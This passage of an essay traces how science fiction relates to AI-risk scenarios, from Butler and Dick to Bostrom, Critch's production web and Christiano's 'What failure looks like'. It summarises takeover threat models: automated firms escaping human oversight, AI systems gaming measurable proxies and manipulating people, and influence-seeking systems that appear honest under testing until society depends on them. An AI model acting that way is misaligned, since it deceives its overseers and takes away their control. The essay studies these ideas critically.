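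Kaczynski's first outcome describes gradual disempowerment in about two hundred words, and its last step is the weakest. People already depend on power stations that very few of them could run, yet they can still close one and build another. His argument holds only if nobody can replace the machines one at a time or use some of them to check the others, and he does not explain why that would happen.

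Much of the passage resembles earlier fiction about machine rule. Butler had already described humans depending on machines and being domesticated by them, and Williamson had described humans being treated for unhappiness. But Kaczynski names no story and cites no source in these paragraphs.

The evidence about Kaczynski's reading is unusually good, because the FBI took his journals, notes and drafts from his cabin and the University of Michigan now holds copies of many of them. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, used these papers to test claims about where Kaczynski's ideology came from. He distinguishes between how closely Kaczynski's concepts resemble other people's and whether there is evidence that Kaczynski took them from those people. According to UnHerd, Fleming traces the main ideas to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist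 Martin Seligman. Some resemblances that readers had noticed were coincidences. Kaczynski did not read the technology critic Lewis Mumford, for instance, until after he had sent the manifesto to the newspapers.

Fleming wanted to know whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist, not whether he had read Williamson. Kaczynski could still have drawn on a forgotten paperback, but no known document traces the passage to fiction, and Ellul, who described technology as a system that no one controls, is a more likely source. The resemblance to Butler and Williamson therefore remains in the lowest grade of evidence.

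Joy is much more open about stories. As a teenager he read Asimov's *I, Robot* and loved *Star Trek*. When he thought about Kaczynski's passage, he remembered a Frank Herbert novel about an engineered plague, and the Borg, the part-robot villains of *Star Trek*. He wondered why he had not worried earlier, since science fiction was full of such disasters. His answer is that people have grown used to constant scientific breakthroughs and accept new technology too readily. His account suggests that fiction also made the danger easier to dismiss. He had always placed sentient robots "in the realm of science fiction", until a conversation with someone he respected changed his view.

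Joy also has an indirect link to Butler, because he quotes George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history named after Butler's letter. When Joy shared his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and we would get used to them. The contented Erewhonians say much the same, though nothing suggests that Hillis was thinking of them.

Joy soon moved from dependence to his main fear, self-replication, because one robot can become many while a bomb explodes only once. He wanted researchers to give up work on the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

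### Bostrom's whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives slow catastrophes their own category. He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he sorts such risks into four classes. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into anything more advanced. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost completely disappeared.

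Bostrom says in a note that the names come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper. Asimov's character Byerley also quotes the poem, and Christiano used "whimper" for one of the slow failures he described in 2019. The poem is famous enough to explain these references without any borrowing from Asimov, though a reader could easily take them as a sign of his influence on AI safety.

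The whimper that worried Bostrom most comes from competition. He sets it out in eleven steps, which he calls "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". Minds that run on computers can copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly. The activities most rewarded in their world may not be the ones we value. Some minds, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on unproductive activities such as play, and minds that spent nothing on such activities would outcompete them.

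How much the hobbyists lose depends on property rights. In an invented example, hobbyists and non-hobbyists start with equal wealth, which grows by 5 percent a year for the hobbyists and 10 percent for the others. After fifty years the hobbyists are more than eleven times as rich as when they began, but their share of the total has fallen from 50 percent to 9. If the law protects their property almost perfectly, they lose only this share. If it doesn't, the others can take what they have, and the hobbyists die out. Bostrom calls these the relative and absolute senses of being "outcompeted". They correspond closely to relative and absolute disempowerment, although he was writing about wealth and survival rather than political influence.

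A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concludes that the only escape may be a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he calls a singleton and which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

That reverses the first of the nine assumptions. In most machine-rule stories people lose control because one machine governs everything, but in Bostrom's whimper they may lose what they value because no single power does. Butler's competing machines are closer to this scenario than Asimov's co-operating ones. The remedy, a single governing power, resembles the rule by the Machines that Asimov's Susan Calvin thought might be wonderful.

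Bostrom classes a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence, the kind of ruling machine found in fiction, as a shriek rather than a whimper. He uses *Brave New World* to illustrate a crunch, in which a world government permanently stops progress. His whimpers may take a very long time and do not involve presidents who have lost their power. The later scenarios share his competitive mechanism but apply it to present-day governments and firms.

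### The good-story bias

In the same paper, Bostrom warns that if films, television and novels shape readers' sense of which futures are realistic, readers should suspect themselves of overrating any future that makes a good story. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nobody replaces it. Such an event may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Anyone who believes in this bias should therefore raise their probability estimates for boring futures and lower them for dramatic ones.

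Bostrom's reasoning is conditional, and he does not measure how strong the effect is. He calls research on how people perceive risk "active but rather messy". He also does not suggest how large the correction should be, and readers could easily overcorrect, since dull predictions can be wrong too. He still recommends fiction in a footnote, citing *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as ways to imagine disaster.

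The good-story bias is still a useful test for the nine assumptions, several of which clearly help a plot. A story is easier to follow if the machine has a plan, and a mystery needs somebody to discover the truth. Someone who adapts such a story into a forecast should ask whether those elements would be there if no reader had to be entertained. A slow, legal handover of power less obviously helps a plot, and Asimov's and Alfvén's accounts of it contain very little action. The bias is therefore no reason to consider such a handover less likely, though that doesn't make it likely.

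### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, took the warning further. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them first asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He responded with an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), which quotes Bostrom's remark about films. The essay's argument can be set out in five premises.

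1. Storytellers choose events to suit a story, and the requirements of forecasting are different.

2. A story has to follow a single line of events. Its author cannot write "I don't know" or attach probabilities. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45.

3. Each added detail makes the whole less probable, but a short label such as "*The Matrix*" makes the details feel like one simple idea.

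4. When there are very many possible answers, most of the work goes into finding one that deserves attention. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that work.

5. Stories affect people who do not believe them. Viewers treat a film as if it were history from another planet, and ask whether it will happen again here.

He concludes that nobody should begin a discussion of the future from a film or novel.

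Yudkowsky explains the fourth premise using bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. It takes a hundred bits to pick one answer out of about a million trillion trillion. The first 98 bits leave only four answers, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach those four. A person who starts with *The Matrix* acts as if someone had already narrowed the possibilities to a few films.

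The argument is convincing as a ban on using stories as evidence. Writers invent their facts, so ten novels in which machines govern badly do not show that machines would. Yudkowsky catches himself making this mistake in a conversation about Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Somebody had cited a character with a computer link in his brain who did not seem very powerful, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that he was fictional and so not evidence at all. Yudkowsky does allow a small exception, since Vinge's portrayal might reflect Vinge's own forecast and would then deserve as much weight as that forecast.

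The case against using stories as illustrations is weaker. Even if the first four premises are true, they don't count against a writer who has already argued that machines can follow a rule too literally and then mentions "With Folded Hands" to help the reader picture it. Only the fifth still applies, because the vivid example may make the danger feel more probable than the argument has shown.

The hardest case is the use of stories as a source of hypotheses. The fourth premise counts against it, because nothing yet justifies putting a novelist's idea on the list. But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. A researcher can take the powerless official from Asimov, drop the positronic brains and the First Law, and look for evidence about real officials. The argument rules out taking the whole plot and debating only whether it will happen. Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that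 remembered stories stop people from thinking of anything else. He supports it with a quotation from a novel, Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, and one amused reader wondered whether the irony was intentional.

### Replies from his readers

Comments on *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* continued for years and include better objections than that. One reply argued that people who read no science fiction do worse, because they picture the future as the present with jetpacks, while someone who has read about a hundred different futures knows that many are possible. On this view, the problem is reading too few stories. This fairly answers the fourth premise, as long as the hundred stories do not all share the same assumptions. Writers of machine-rule stories, at least, disagree about most things.

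Another commenter compared a reference to fiction to a compressed computer file. Asking "Have you seen *The Matrix*?" is much quicker than explaining a simulated world from scratch, but the reference also brings in a lot of unwanted material. A third, who was writing a paper about self-replicating machines that might destroy civilisations, decided to credit the novelist Fred Saberhagen with the concept and move on. As a rule of thumb, that commenter suggested mentioning a story if it is directly relevant, deserves the credit, and will not distort the reader's judgement too much.

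One exchange shows how hard it can be to tell influence from coincidence. A commenter recalled realising, after reading Asimov, that robots who obeyed the First Law literally would lock everyone in padded cells to keep them from harm. Somebody replied that this was the premise of "With Folded Hands", which the commenter had never read. This suggests that two people had reached the same idea separately, both starting from Asimov. But when the conversation turned to the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a computer takes over the world to protect humanity, the commenter said they might have got the idea from the film and could no longer tell.

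### Why later writers name so few stories

Yudkowsky's argument might explain why writers of gradual scenarios seldom mention fiction. The timing fits, because Turing, Wiener and Joy, who wrote before he made it, all named stories openly. Both warnings also entered the shared vocabulary of LessWrong, a web forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and where Christiano posted *What failure looks like*. Its reference page *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003, and its page *Good-Story Bias* credits Bostrom.

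The comments suggest that reputation was a second motive. The commenter who credited Saberhagen had given a talk on the subject and noticed that some listeners did not take the question very seriously once it came with a science-fiction reference. Another commenter thought it best never to refer to science fiction.

Still, this explanation is an inference. No scenario writer is known to have said that he left out a story because of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Kokotajlo's warning about learning from fiction comes closest, but it does not explain why his own scenario cites no stories. The reason may be simpler: research papers in any field rarely cite novels, and a writer who took nothing from a story has no reason to cite it.

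If the norm does discourage citations, however, a missing citation is weaker evidence that a writer borrowed nothing. Suppose a writer is 50 percent likely to have borrowed from a story, and that writers who did not borrow never cite one. If half of borrowers normally cite their source, a missing citation lowers the probability of borrowing from 50 percent to 33 percent. If the norm means that only one borrower in ten does so, the probability falls only to 47 percent.

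## 2014 to 2023: the automated economy that no longer needs people

Scenario writers seldom mention fiction, but Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), he described automated factories that cover the Earth by building more factories, and added in brackets that Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" bore "a strong resemblance" to this. In both works, the economy keeps producing after it no longer needs people. Several other stories and scenarios describe such an economy, but most of them don't convincingly explain who uses the goods.

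### Pohl's consumers and Dick's factories

Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954) is a comedy about having too much. Robots produce so many goods that people must meet consumption quotas. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), the quotas avoid waste and keep mass production going. The poorest people have to consume the most. According to EBSCO, the government issues ration stamps that oblige people to use things up, and anyone who falls behind gets more stamps. Morey Fry has married a woman whose family is rich, so she grew up with very little to consume. The couple stuff themselves with food and break the law by throwing away things they have hardly used.

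Morey's solution is to let his robots do the consuming, and the authorities make him a hero for it. According to SFcrowsnest's *Midas World by Frederick Pohl (book review)*, the law changes so that robots can spend. Ansible's *Frederik Pohl* notes that the Ration Board also requires the robots to have "satisfaction circuits", and calls the whole premise daft. It is daft, since a government with too many shirts could make fewer. But Pohl saw that an economy without human customers needs customers of some other kind.

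Dick's "Autofac" (1955) appeared in the same magazine, *Galaxy*, nineteen months later. Early in a world war, engineers set up a network of automatic factories to supply the population. Five years later the war is over, but the factories still deliver food, clothes and razor blades to survivors who would rather run industry themselves. Three men smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. When they load the boxes back on, the truck tips them off again. They then write on a complaint form that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word means nothing, so the factory sends a talking machine to find out more.

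One of the men, O'Neill, asks the machine to shut the network down. It replies that the factories will stop only when their output duplicates what people produce elsewhere. People produce nothing elsewhere, because the network owns all the equipment and won't give it up until they do. The factories follow this rule exactly, and it must have looked sensible to whoever wrote it.

The network's designers gave it first claim to the planet's minerals, and it is using them up. The factories do not compete for them, because each has its own territory and their vehicles ignore each other. O'Neill makes them compete by piling up tungsten halfway between the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories, which have both run short of it. Their machines fight over the heap, both factories start making weapons and looking for allies, and the deliveries to people stop. Thirteen months later the settlements are close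 to barbarism, and O'Neill is no longer sure that this is what he wanted. Deep under a wrecked factory, some machinery is still running and firing off metal seeds that grow into miniature factories.

Dick said in 1976 that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop something like a survival instinct. But his factories have no market. They make milk because their instructions list it as essential, whether or not anyone wants it.

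### Stross's companies

In *Accelerando*, Charles Stross (2005) imagines companies that are themselves automated. An inventor named Manfred goes to Rome to "set the companies free" and break the Italian state. By then, the divisions of a broken-up Microsoft have already automated their legal departments. They create subsidiaries, sell shares in them and swap ownership so quickly that each company no longer exists by the time its tax demand arrives. A few decades later, self-aware corporations have replaced humans as the dominant power.

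The markets that follow run on Economics 2.0, which allocates resources better than capitalism did. No human can take part without what Stross calls "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". People who settle on Saturn get free food, housing and even monster trucks. They are richer than any earlier society but poor and backward compared with their neighbours, which closely matches the idea of relative disempowerment. Their laws forbid forming limited liability companies, and a guide for new arrivals warns them not to sign contracts with anything that runs Economics 2.0. The settlers' comfort is not secure, because by the later chapters their more advanced neighbours may take the Earth apart for building material.

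Marszalski points out in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that economic thinkers from the mercantilists to the neoliberals all saw the economy as a way to meet human needs. Stross describes an economy that works better than ever but has stopped meeting those needs.

At least one writer on AI risk has read *Accelerando* as a scenario. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* reprints long passages from the novel for people who expect AI to advance slowly, with many competing powers, but have not pictured where that leads. The post also notes that Stross was not trying to bring about a political outcome, which removes one source of bias, but needed a story that humans could follow, which adds another. This is a fair application of Bostrom's warning about good stories. No document connects *Accelerando* to the scenarios that Alexander and Critch wrote later, so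 we can say only that their self-running companies resemble Stross's.

### Bostrom's Disneyland

The scenario writers' best-known image of such an economy is "a Disneyland with no children," from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom discusses a future in which billions or trillions of digital minds compete so hard that each has barely enough to survive. The hobbyists he described in 2002 lost out because they spent resources on play. Here he considers whether consciousness might also use resources without helping a mind compete. If so, competition could produce a brilliant technological society in which nobody feels anything. Scott Alexander quoted the passage that July in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

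Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" is a society in which no one is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning a world without humans, but a society of happy digital minds would not fit it, even if every human had died. Bostrom presents the empty society as an extreme case and does not predict it.

Later readers often saw the phrase without this context. *Takeoff & Takeover* (Raemon, 2022), a collection of essays on how AI might take over, opens with a shortened version of the passage. This version leaves out the competing minds, so readers don't learn why the park is empty.

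Alexander thought competition of this kind would strip away love, family and art as well. He imagined its end state as a fast-moving soup of tiny economic agents that an outsider would mistake for a new kind of physics. He credited the idea to the novelist Karl Schroeder, who had called something similar "Artificial Nature". He also admitted that the second half of his post should have been a science fiction story, which he was too lazy to write.

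### Alexander's ascended economy

Two years later, in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), Alexander discussed the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by software copies of human brains. He suggested that such an economy might eventually do without the copied minds too. Readers doubted this, so he explained the idea in *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016).

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then automation replaces these people. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the firm and an automated fund owns it. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.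 Each replacement increases profits and the economy keeps growing, but no person benefits.

Alexander names no novel or short story in the post. He says he was "inspired" by the philosopher Nick Land, whom he may have misunderstood, and he compares the result to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer land with more resources. He readily credited Schroeder in 2014, so he probably would have named a story if he had one in mind. Fiction may still have influenced him through Land, whose 1990s essays borrow freely from cyberpunk novels and films. But Alexander does not say which of Land's texts he was thinking of, so this doesn't establish indirect influence.

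He also doubted his own scenario. To show that an economy could run without people, he imagined one company that buys steel to make mining robots and another that buys mining robots to make steel. They could trade with each other forever and fill the universe with both. But he could not see why anyone would set this up. The first companies had to sell to humans, and the next ones had to sell to those companies, so every company should serve some human wish, directly or indirectly. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident.

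An economy could go astray by accident through a long chain of suppliers, each serving its customer slightly badly. In an invented example, a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human, and each passes on 99 percent of what its customer wanted, so the mine serves only about 37 percent of what the human wanted. Alexander did not know how much of an economy could go astray like this. He mentions two pricing algorithms that pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million by responding to each other's prices. Such a loop can end because a price like that is easy to notice and nobody has to pay it.

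Alexander did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before companies had time to automate the whole economy.

Hanson answered the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*. He thought Alexander disliked seeing civilisation move away from the habits of our forager ancestors, and did not accept larger populations, more comfort and longer lives as compensation. This is a reasonable defence of Hanson's own future, which has many minds that could enjoy those things, but a weaker defence of an economy with nobody in it.

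### Critch's production web

Critch lists Alexander's ascended economy among the earlier ideas he builds on, and he takes it much more seriously than Alexander did. His main scenario, the production web, ends with human extinction. The first version, 1a, begins with office software.

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and rival technology companies use it to build management assistants. The assistants analyze a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relationships, and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let the software manage people directly, even to settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

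The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. They cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and a new group of manufacturers can build almost anything with robots. Together, these companies no longer need anything from outside. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the companies have no human workers left, and their former workers have very generous retirement packages.

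Each company now aims, roughly, to maximise production. Its real goal is encoded in a huge set of numerical parameters that somebody tuned during the early boom to produce good business results. People are still doing well at this stage, because the companies sell them goods very cheaply. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail and can no longer work out how the companies produce so much at such low cost.

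The companies still have boards, but their members are worried and overwhelmed, and cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. The courts can't help either, because competition law is meant to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. By the time everyone is certain that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then have no more reason to please anyone. They gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

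Critch also wrote a fast version, 1d, in which automated organisations cover the planet little more than a year after their first deals. During that time, one of them builds free houses for people. Each of their factories takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would multiply into more than 60 million in ten days. Critch compares this version to "Autofac".

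The comparison only just counts as stated influence, because it comes in a bracketed note after the scenario and Critch does not claim to have had Dick in mind while writing. He applies it to the self-copying factories, not to the slow decline in 1a, where he mentions no story. Yet 1a has at least as much in common with "Autofac", including the steady deliveries, the exhausted resources and a public that cannot turn off the supply.

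### Three routes to the same ending

Critch wrote several versions of the production web story to show that the outcome does not depend on which actor takes each step. He calls the production web a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one friend stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to keep one person away.

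The three slow versions differ in who does what.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work goes first | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| What happens to banking | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business |
| What governments do | They lose track of the companies | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others follow |
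| How it ends | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In 1c, people even ask their governments to shut the companies down. The governments do nothing because they find that a shutdown would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch attributes the common ending to competitive pressure, which he compares to a control loop. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm when a window is open by running the heating for longer. Competition corrects departures from faster production in a similar way. A bank that refuses to speed up loses its customers to one that will, so the outcome is the same whichever bank refuses. Making one company's AI safer, or closing that company, leaves the pressure in place, so Critch also wants agreements that reduce the pressure on all companies.

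Critch wrote all three versions, so their shared ending illustrates his claim that the ending is robust but does not prove it. The evidence has to come from real markets, and Critch notes that competition does not always lower standards. In some industries it has pushed them towards the middle or the top.

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the discussion under the post. He asked why any company would want to maximise production if its AI was doing what the shareholders wanted. He argued that such a company could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still give the proceeds to its owners. If food ran short, it would work on producing more. Christiano thought the scenario only worked if the individual AI systems were already misaligned, and in that case competition was not the main problem.

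Critch replied with a more detailed account of a single firm. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the board can check it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals are skipping theirs, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them, perhaps after it warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to agree. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. A system that is 99.99 percent aligned may still be unsafe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

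That calculation assumes that small errors accumulate uncorrected, but the skipped meetings would have corrected them. Christiano and Critch mainly disagreed about how much a company would sacrifice by continuing to look after people. Christiano thought it would be very little. Critch agreed about the long run, but he expected the early race to be so close that even a small handicap would decide it. Neither had figures for this. The boardroom example is still more convincing than anything in the original scenario, because it shows a particular person giving up a particular power for an ordinary reason.

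### Laine's dead planet

Rudolf Laine returned the empty economy to fiction in his short story "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023). Two explorers, Alice and Charlie, orbit a silent planet whose land is almost entirely covered by grey factories. They have come for help against an unknown force that is spreading between the stars and threatens their home. They send down rovers, and a convoy of trucks runs over one without slowing, apparently by accident. Another gets into a factory where robot arms are sewing black eyes onto purple plush toys. Elsewhere, machines build millions of electric cars, and other machines recycle them without anyone having driven them.

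A rover finds a skeleton and a cabinet of disks in a cave by the sea. The disks hold a film of the planet's history, and its lines from Lincoln, Churchill and Martin Luther King show the reader that the planet is Earth and the explorers are the aliens. The rest of the film consists of headlines. Chief executives use AI to write their emails, and then one resigns because the job is pointless. Automated companies earn two and a half times the usual returns. A prime minister reassures the public that the statistics have never looked so good. The government orders a raid on a company, but the largely automated police do not carry it out. They explain that this is still far from "the sci-fi scenario" in which police cars rebel.

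At the end of the film, the last person alive says, "On paper, I am rich beyond all imagination," but he has no influence over the world and cannot find food. Companies prefer AI customers, which are more lucrative. His wealth is like nominal authority in that it is a formal claim on things he can no longer get.

Laine says that his title comes from Bostrom and that his outline of events owes most to *What failure looks like*, Christiano's 2019 essay on slow failure. The stated influence here therefore runs in the opposite direction, from scenarios to fiction. The story also shows how a resemblance can mislead anyone looking for borrowings. Laine's automated companies, which buy and sell only among themselves, look very much like Alexander's, yet in a later review of his own story he said he had only recently discovered what Alexander and Critch had written about the same questions. Both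 Laine and Alexander had read Bostrom, which may be enough to explain the likeness.

In the review, Laine says he wanted to write about a kind of AI catastrophe that others had neglected, since the few realistic stories he knew of involved a fast, direct takeover. A slow takeover is hard to dramatise because it consists of many people following local incentives until a proxy such as profit has displaced what they cared about. Bostrom's phrase gave him a way to picture it. He hoped that stories like his would replace "decades of Terminator comparisons".

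### Who buys the goods?

One reader asked Laine who was buying all these products and why other AIs, if they were the customers, would pay for things they could not use. The reader also wondered what had happened to the service industry, which needs people to serve, and why the shareholders had not sold their shares once they saw where things were going. The reader expected a milder result, in which the owners of automated companies became permanently and enormously rich.

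Alexander had heard much the same in 2016. The first commenter under his post could imagine software replacing managers and investors, but not consumers, because there were seven billion of them. The commenter added that even if nearly all of them became economically useless, a few million very rich people who owned the first AIs would still want things.

Laine agreed that his exact scenario was unlikely but defended the general type. He said it needs AIs of a particular strength, with goals that are not very coherent and no single system in charge. They also have to pursue their proxies badly enough that humans die out, but not so badly that the world becomes unrecognisable. When someone suggested that language models already understand what people mean by shareholder value, he answered that a system can use the phrase correctly and still do terrible things to the physical world.

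This is candid, but it leaves open who buys the toys. Part of the objection is easy to answer, because companies often buy things for production rather than enjoyment. A steelmaker buys mining robots to help make steel, and Alexander's two companies could carry on like that for as long as the ore lasted. Selling shares would not stop them either, because somebody else would own the shares. Plush toys are harder to explain because they can't be used to make anything else, so a company whose income came from other machines should drop them early. The toys are Laine's most memorable detail but probably also his least plausible, as we would expect from Bostrom's good-story bias.

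The 1950s stories better explain why an economy without people would still make toys. Dick's factories would keep making them because they were on a list, and Pohl's robots would have circuits for enjoying them. A market without people would be more likely to produce steel, computers and power stations.

### Competition in place of a plan

The automated-economy scenarios keep the legal handover from the nine assumptions. Nobody seizes a company in 1a, and the workers leave with good pensions. The machines are also competent, at least at production. Officials remain as board members and regulators, and people live comfortably until quite late. The truth comes out, but everyone learns it at about the same time, and Critch has no character like Susan Calvin to explain it. Technology keeps improving in Critch's versions, whereas Laine assumed that it had stopped on his planet, because otherwise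 the machines would have spread into space.

Rules set by the machines' makers have little effect. Alexander expected clever companies to find loopholes in any law, as human-run ones already do, and Critch's companies follow parameters that nobody can read. The biggest changes are to the first two assumptions, since no single machine governs and none of the machines has a plan for humanity.

Asimov had to give the Machines a plan to explain why their small errors all push in the same direction. Many events in Critch's scenario also push in the same direction, but he can explain this without a plan, by pointing to which companies survive.

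In an invented example, ninety companies keep their human managers and grow by 2 percent a year, while ten companies of the same initial size automate and grow by 20 percent. After twenty years, the automated companies account for about 74 percent of total production. Someone who saw only the totals might well suspect a plot, even though no manager had changed his mind and no machine had tried to remove one.

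The explanation accounts for the spread of automation, but it does not by itself show why the automated companies would stop paying their owners, which was Christiano's question. It also depends on how much faster the automated companies grow than the others. If they grew by 3 percent instead of 20, they would have only about 12 percent of production after the same twenty years, and legislators would have far more time to write laws.

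When nobody has planned the loss of control, people also have nobody to bargain with. The governments in *Colossus* could at least ask the computer what it wanted. In the production web, a company's board can question its chief executive, who will honestly answer that the company has to keep up with its competitors.

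## 2019 to 2023: leaders without control and people without skills

In March 2019, before he argued with Critch about why automated companies would stop serving their owners, Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like*. It describes officials and generals who keep their posts while the institutions under them stop responding, much like Critch's worried boards. Later that year the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book about controlling AI that warned that people might forget how to run their own civilisation. Christiano's essay names no story, but Russell was discussing E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" in public three years before his book came out.

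### Getting what you measure

Christiano's first example is a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on what sort of society she would help to create, and nobody can test that repeatedly. Christiano expects machine learning, in which computer systems improve by trial and error, to widen the gap between how well the two kinds of task can be done.

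Institutions already tend to pursue goals they can measure. One of his examples is reported crime, a proxy for actual crime. Suppose burglars in a city break into 1,000 homes a year and 600 of the victims tell the police. A patrol scheme that prevents 100 burglaries would cut reports by about 60. A complaint form so tedious that half of those 600 victims give up would cut reports by 300 but prevent no burglaries. A system that tests thousands of measures and keeps whichever lowers reports the most would choose the form over the patrols.

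In *What failure looks like*, the police hide their failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded. Legislation seems to address real problems, and eventually it keeps up this appearance by making people less able to perceive them.

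People fight back for a while by improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses. As society becomes more complicated, that work gets too hard for unaided humans, so they give it to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since they really are getting richer. Christiano thinks "there may not be any discrete point" at which everyone agrees that something is wrong.

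The weakest step in Christiano's scenario is the one where people lose the ability to check. A city that distrusts its police figures can already send interviewers to ask a random sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime. The scenario requires that such checks also fail, or that only AI can interpret them. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk that retells the scenario, Christiano gave as a reason to expect this that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the task quite well, but AI may take over that work too.

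He calls this first kind of failure "going out with a whimper" and the second "going out with a bang". The labels echo the end of T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men", though Christiano mentions neither the poem nor Eliot. He may have taken them from Eliot, from Bostrom's use of "whimpers" in 2002, or from common usage. Bostrom blamed competition between digital minds, while Christiano mainly blames bad measurement.

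### Systems that seek influence

The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that try to gain influence. In training, developers search through many versions of a system and keep adjusting the ones that score well. A system that aims to do its job will score well, but so will one that aims for influence and has worked out that doing its job is the best way to get it. Developers cannot tell the two apart by score alone.

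Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He worried because influence helps with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals might seek it. But training changes systems in small steps, and a system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

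Once AI systems start seeking influence, testing may make things worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. For a long time these systems are useful and look harmless. Their incentives change when society has become so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

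This ending is sudden, but it doesn't involve the surprise attack by one malicious machine that he calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe. Popular pictures of robot revolt therefore influenced the essay at least as something to argue against, although he names no film or book. He also concedes that if AI progressed fast enough, his expectations would look more like "the caricature".

### An order that nobody carries out

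Christiano then describes a version in which no disaster occurs. Police forces, government offices and armies become automated, until leaders find that "despite their nominal authority" they do not control these institutions. Military leaders might give an order that has no effect. They would probably panic and respond strongly, but their response would depend on the same automated systems.

Asimov's World Co-ordinator, Byerley, has no more control than Christiano's generals, but the Machines never defy an order from him. He learns that he isn't in control when Susan Calvin reasons it out in his study. The generals find out when their troops, or whatever has replaced them, fail to move, which makes them more like the president in *Colossus*.

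Calvin can infer what Asimov's Machines are doing because she knows that the First Law binds them, but the leaders in Christiano's *What failure looks like* have no such rule to reason from. In the first half of the essay, reform fails because millions of systems, each pursuing something simple, push against it. The essay describes nothing like the deliberate errors that Asimov's Machines make to remove opponents from their jobs.

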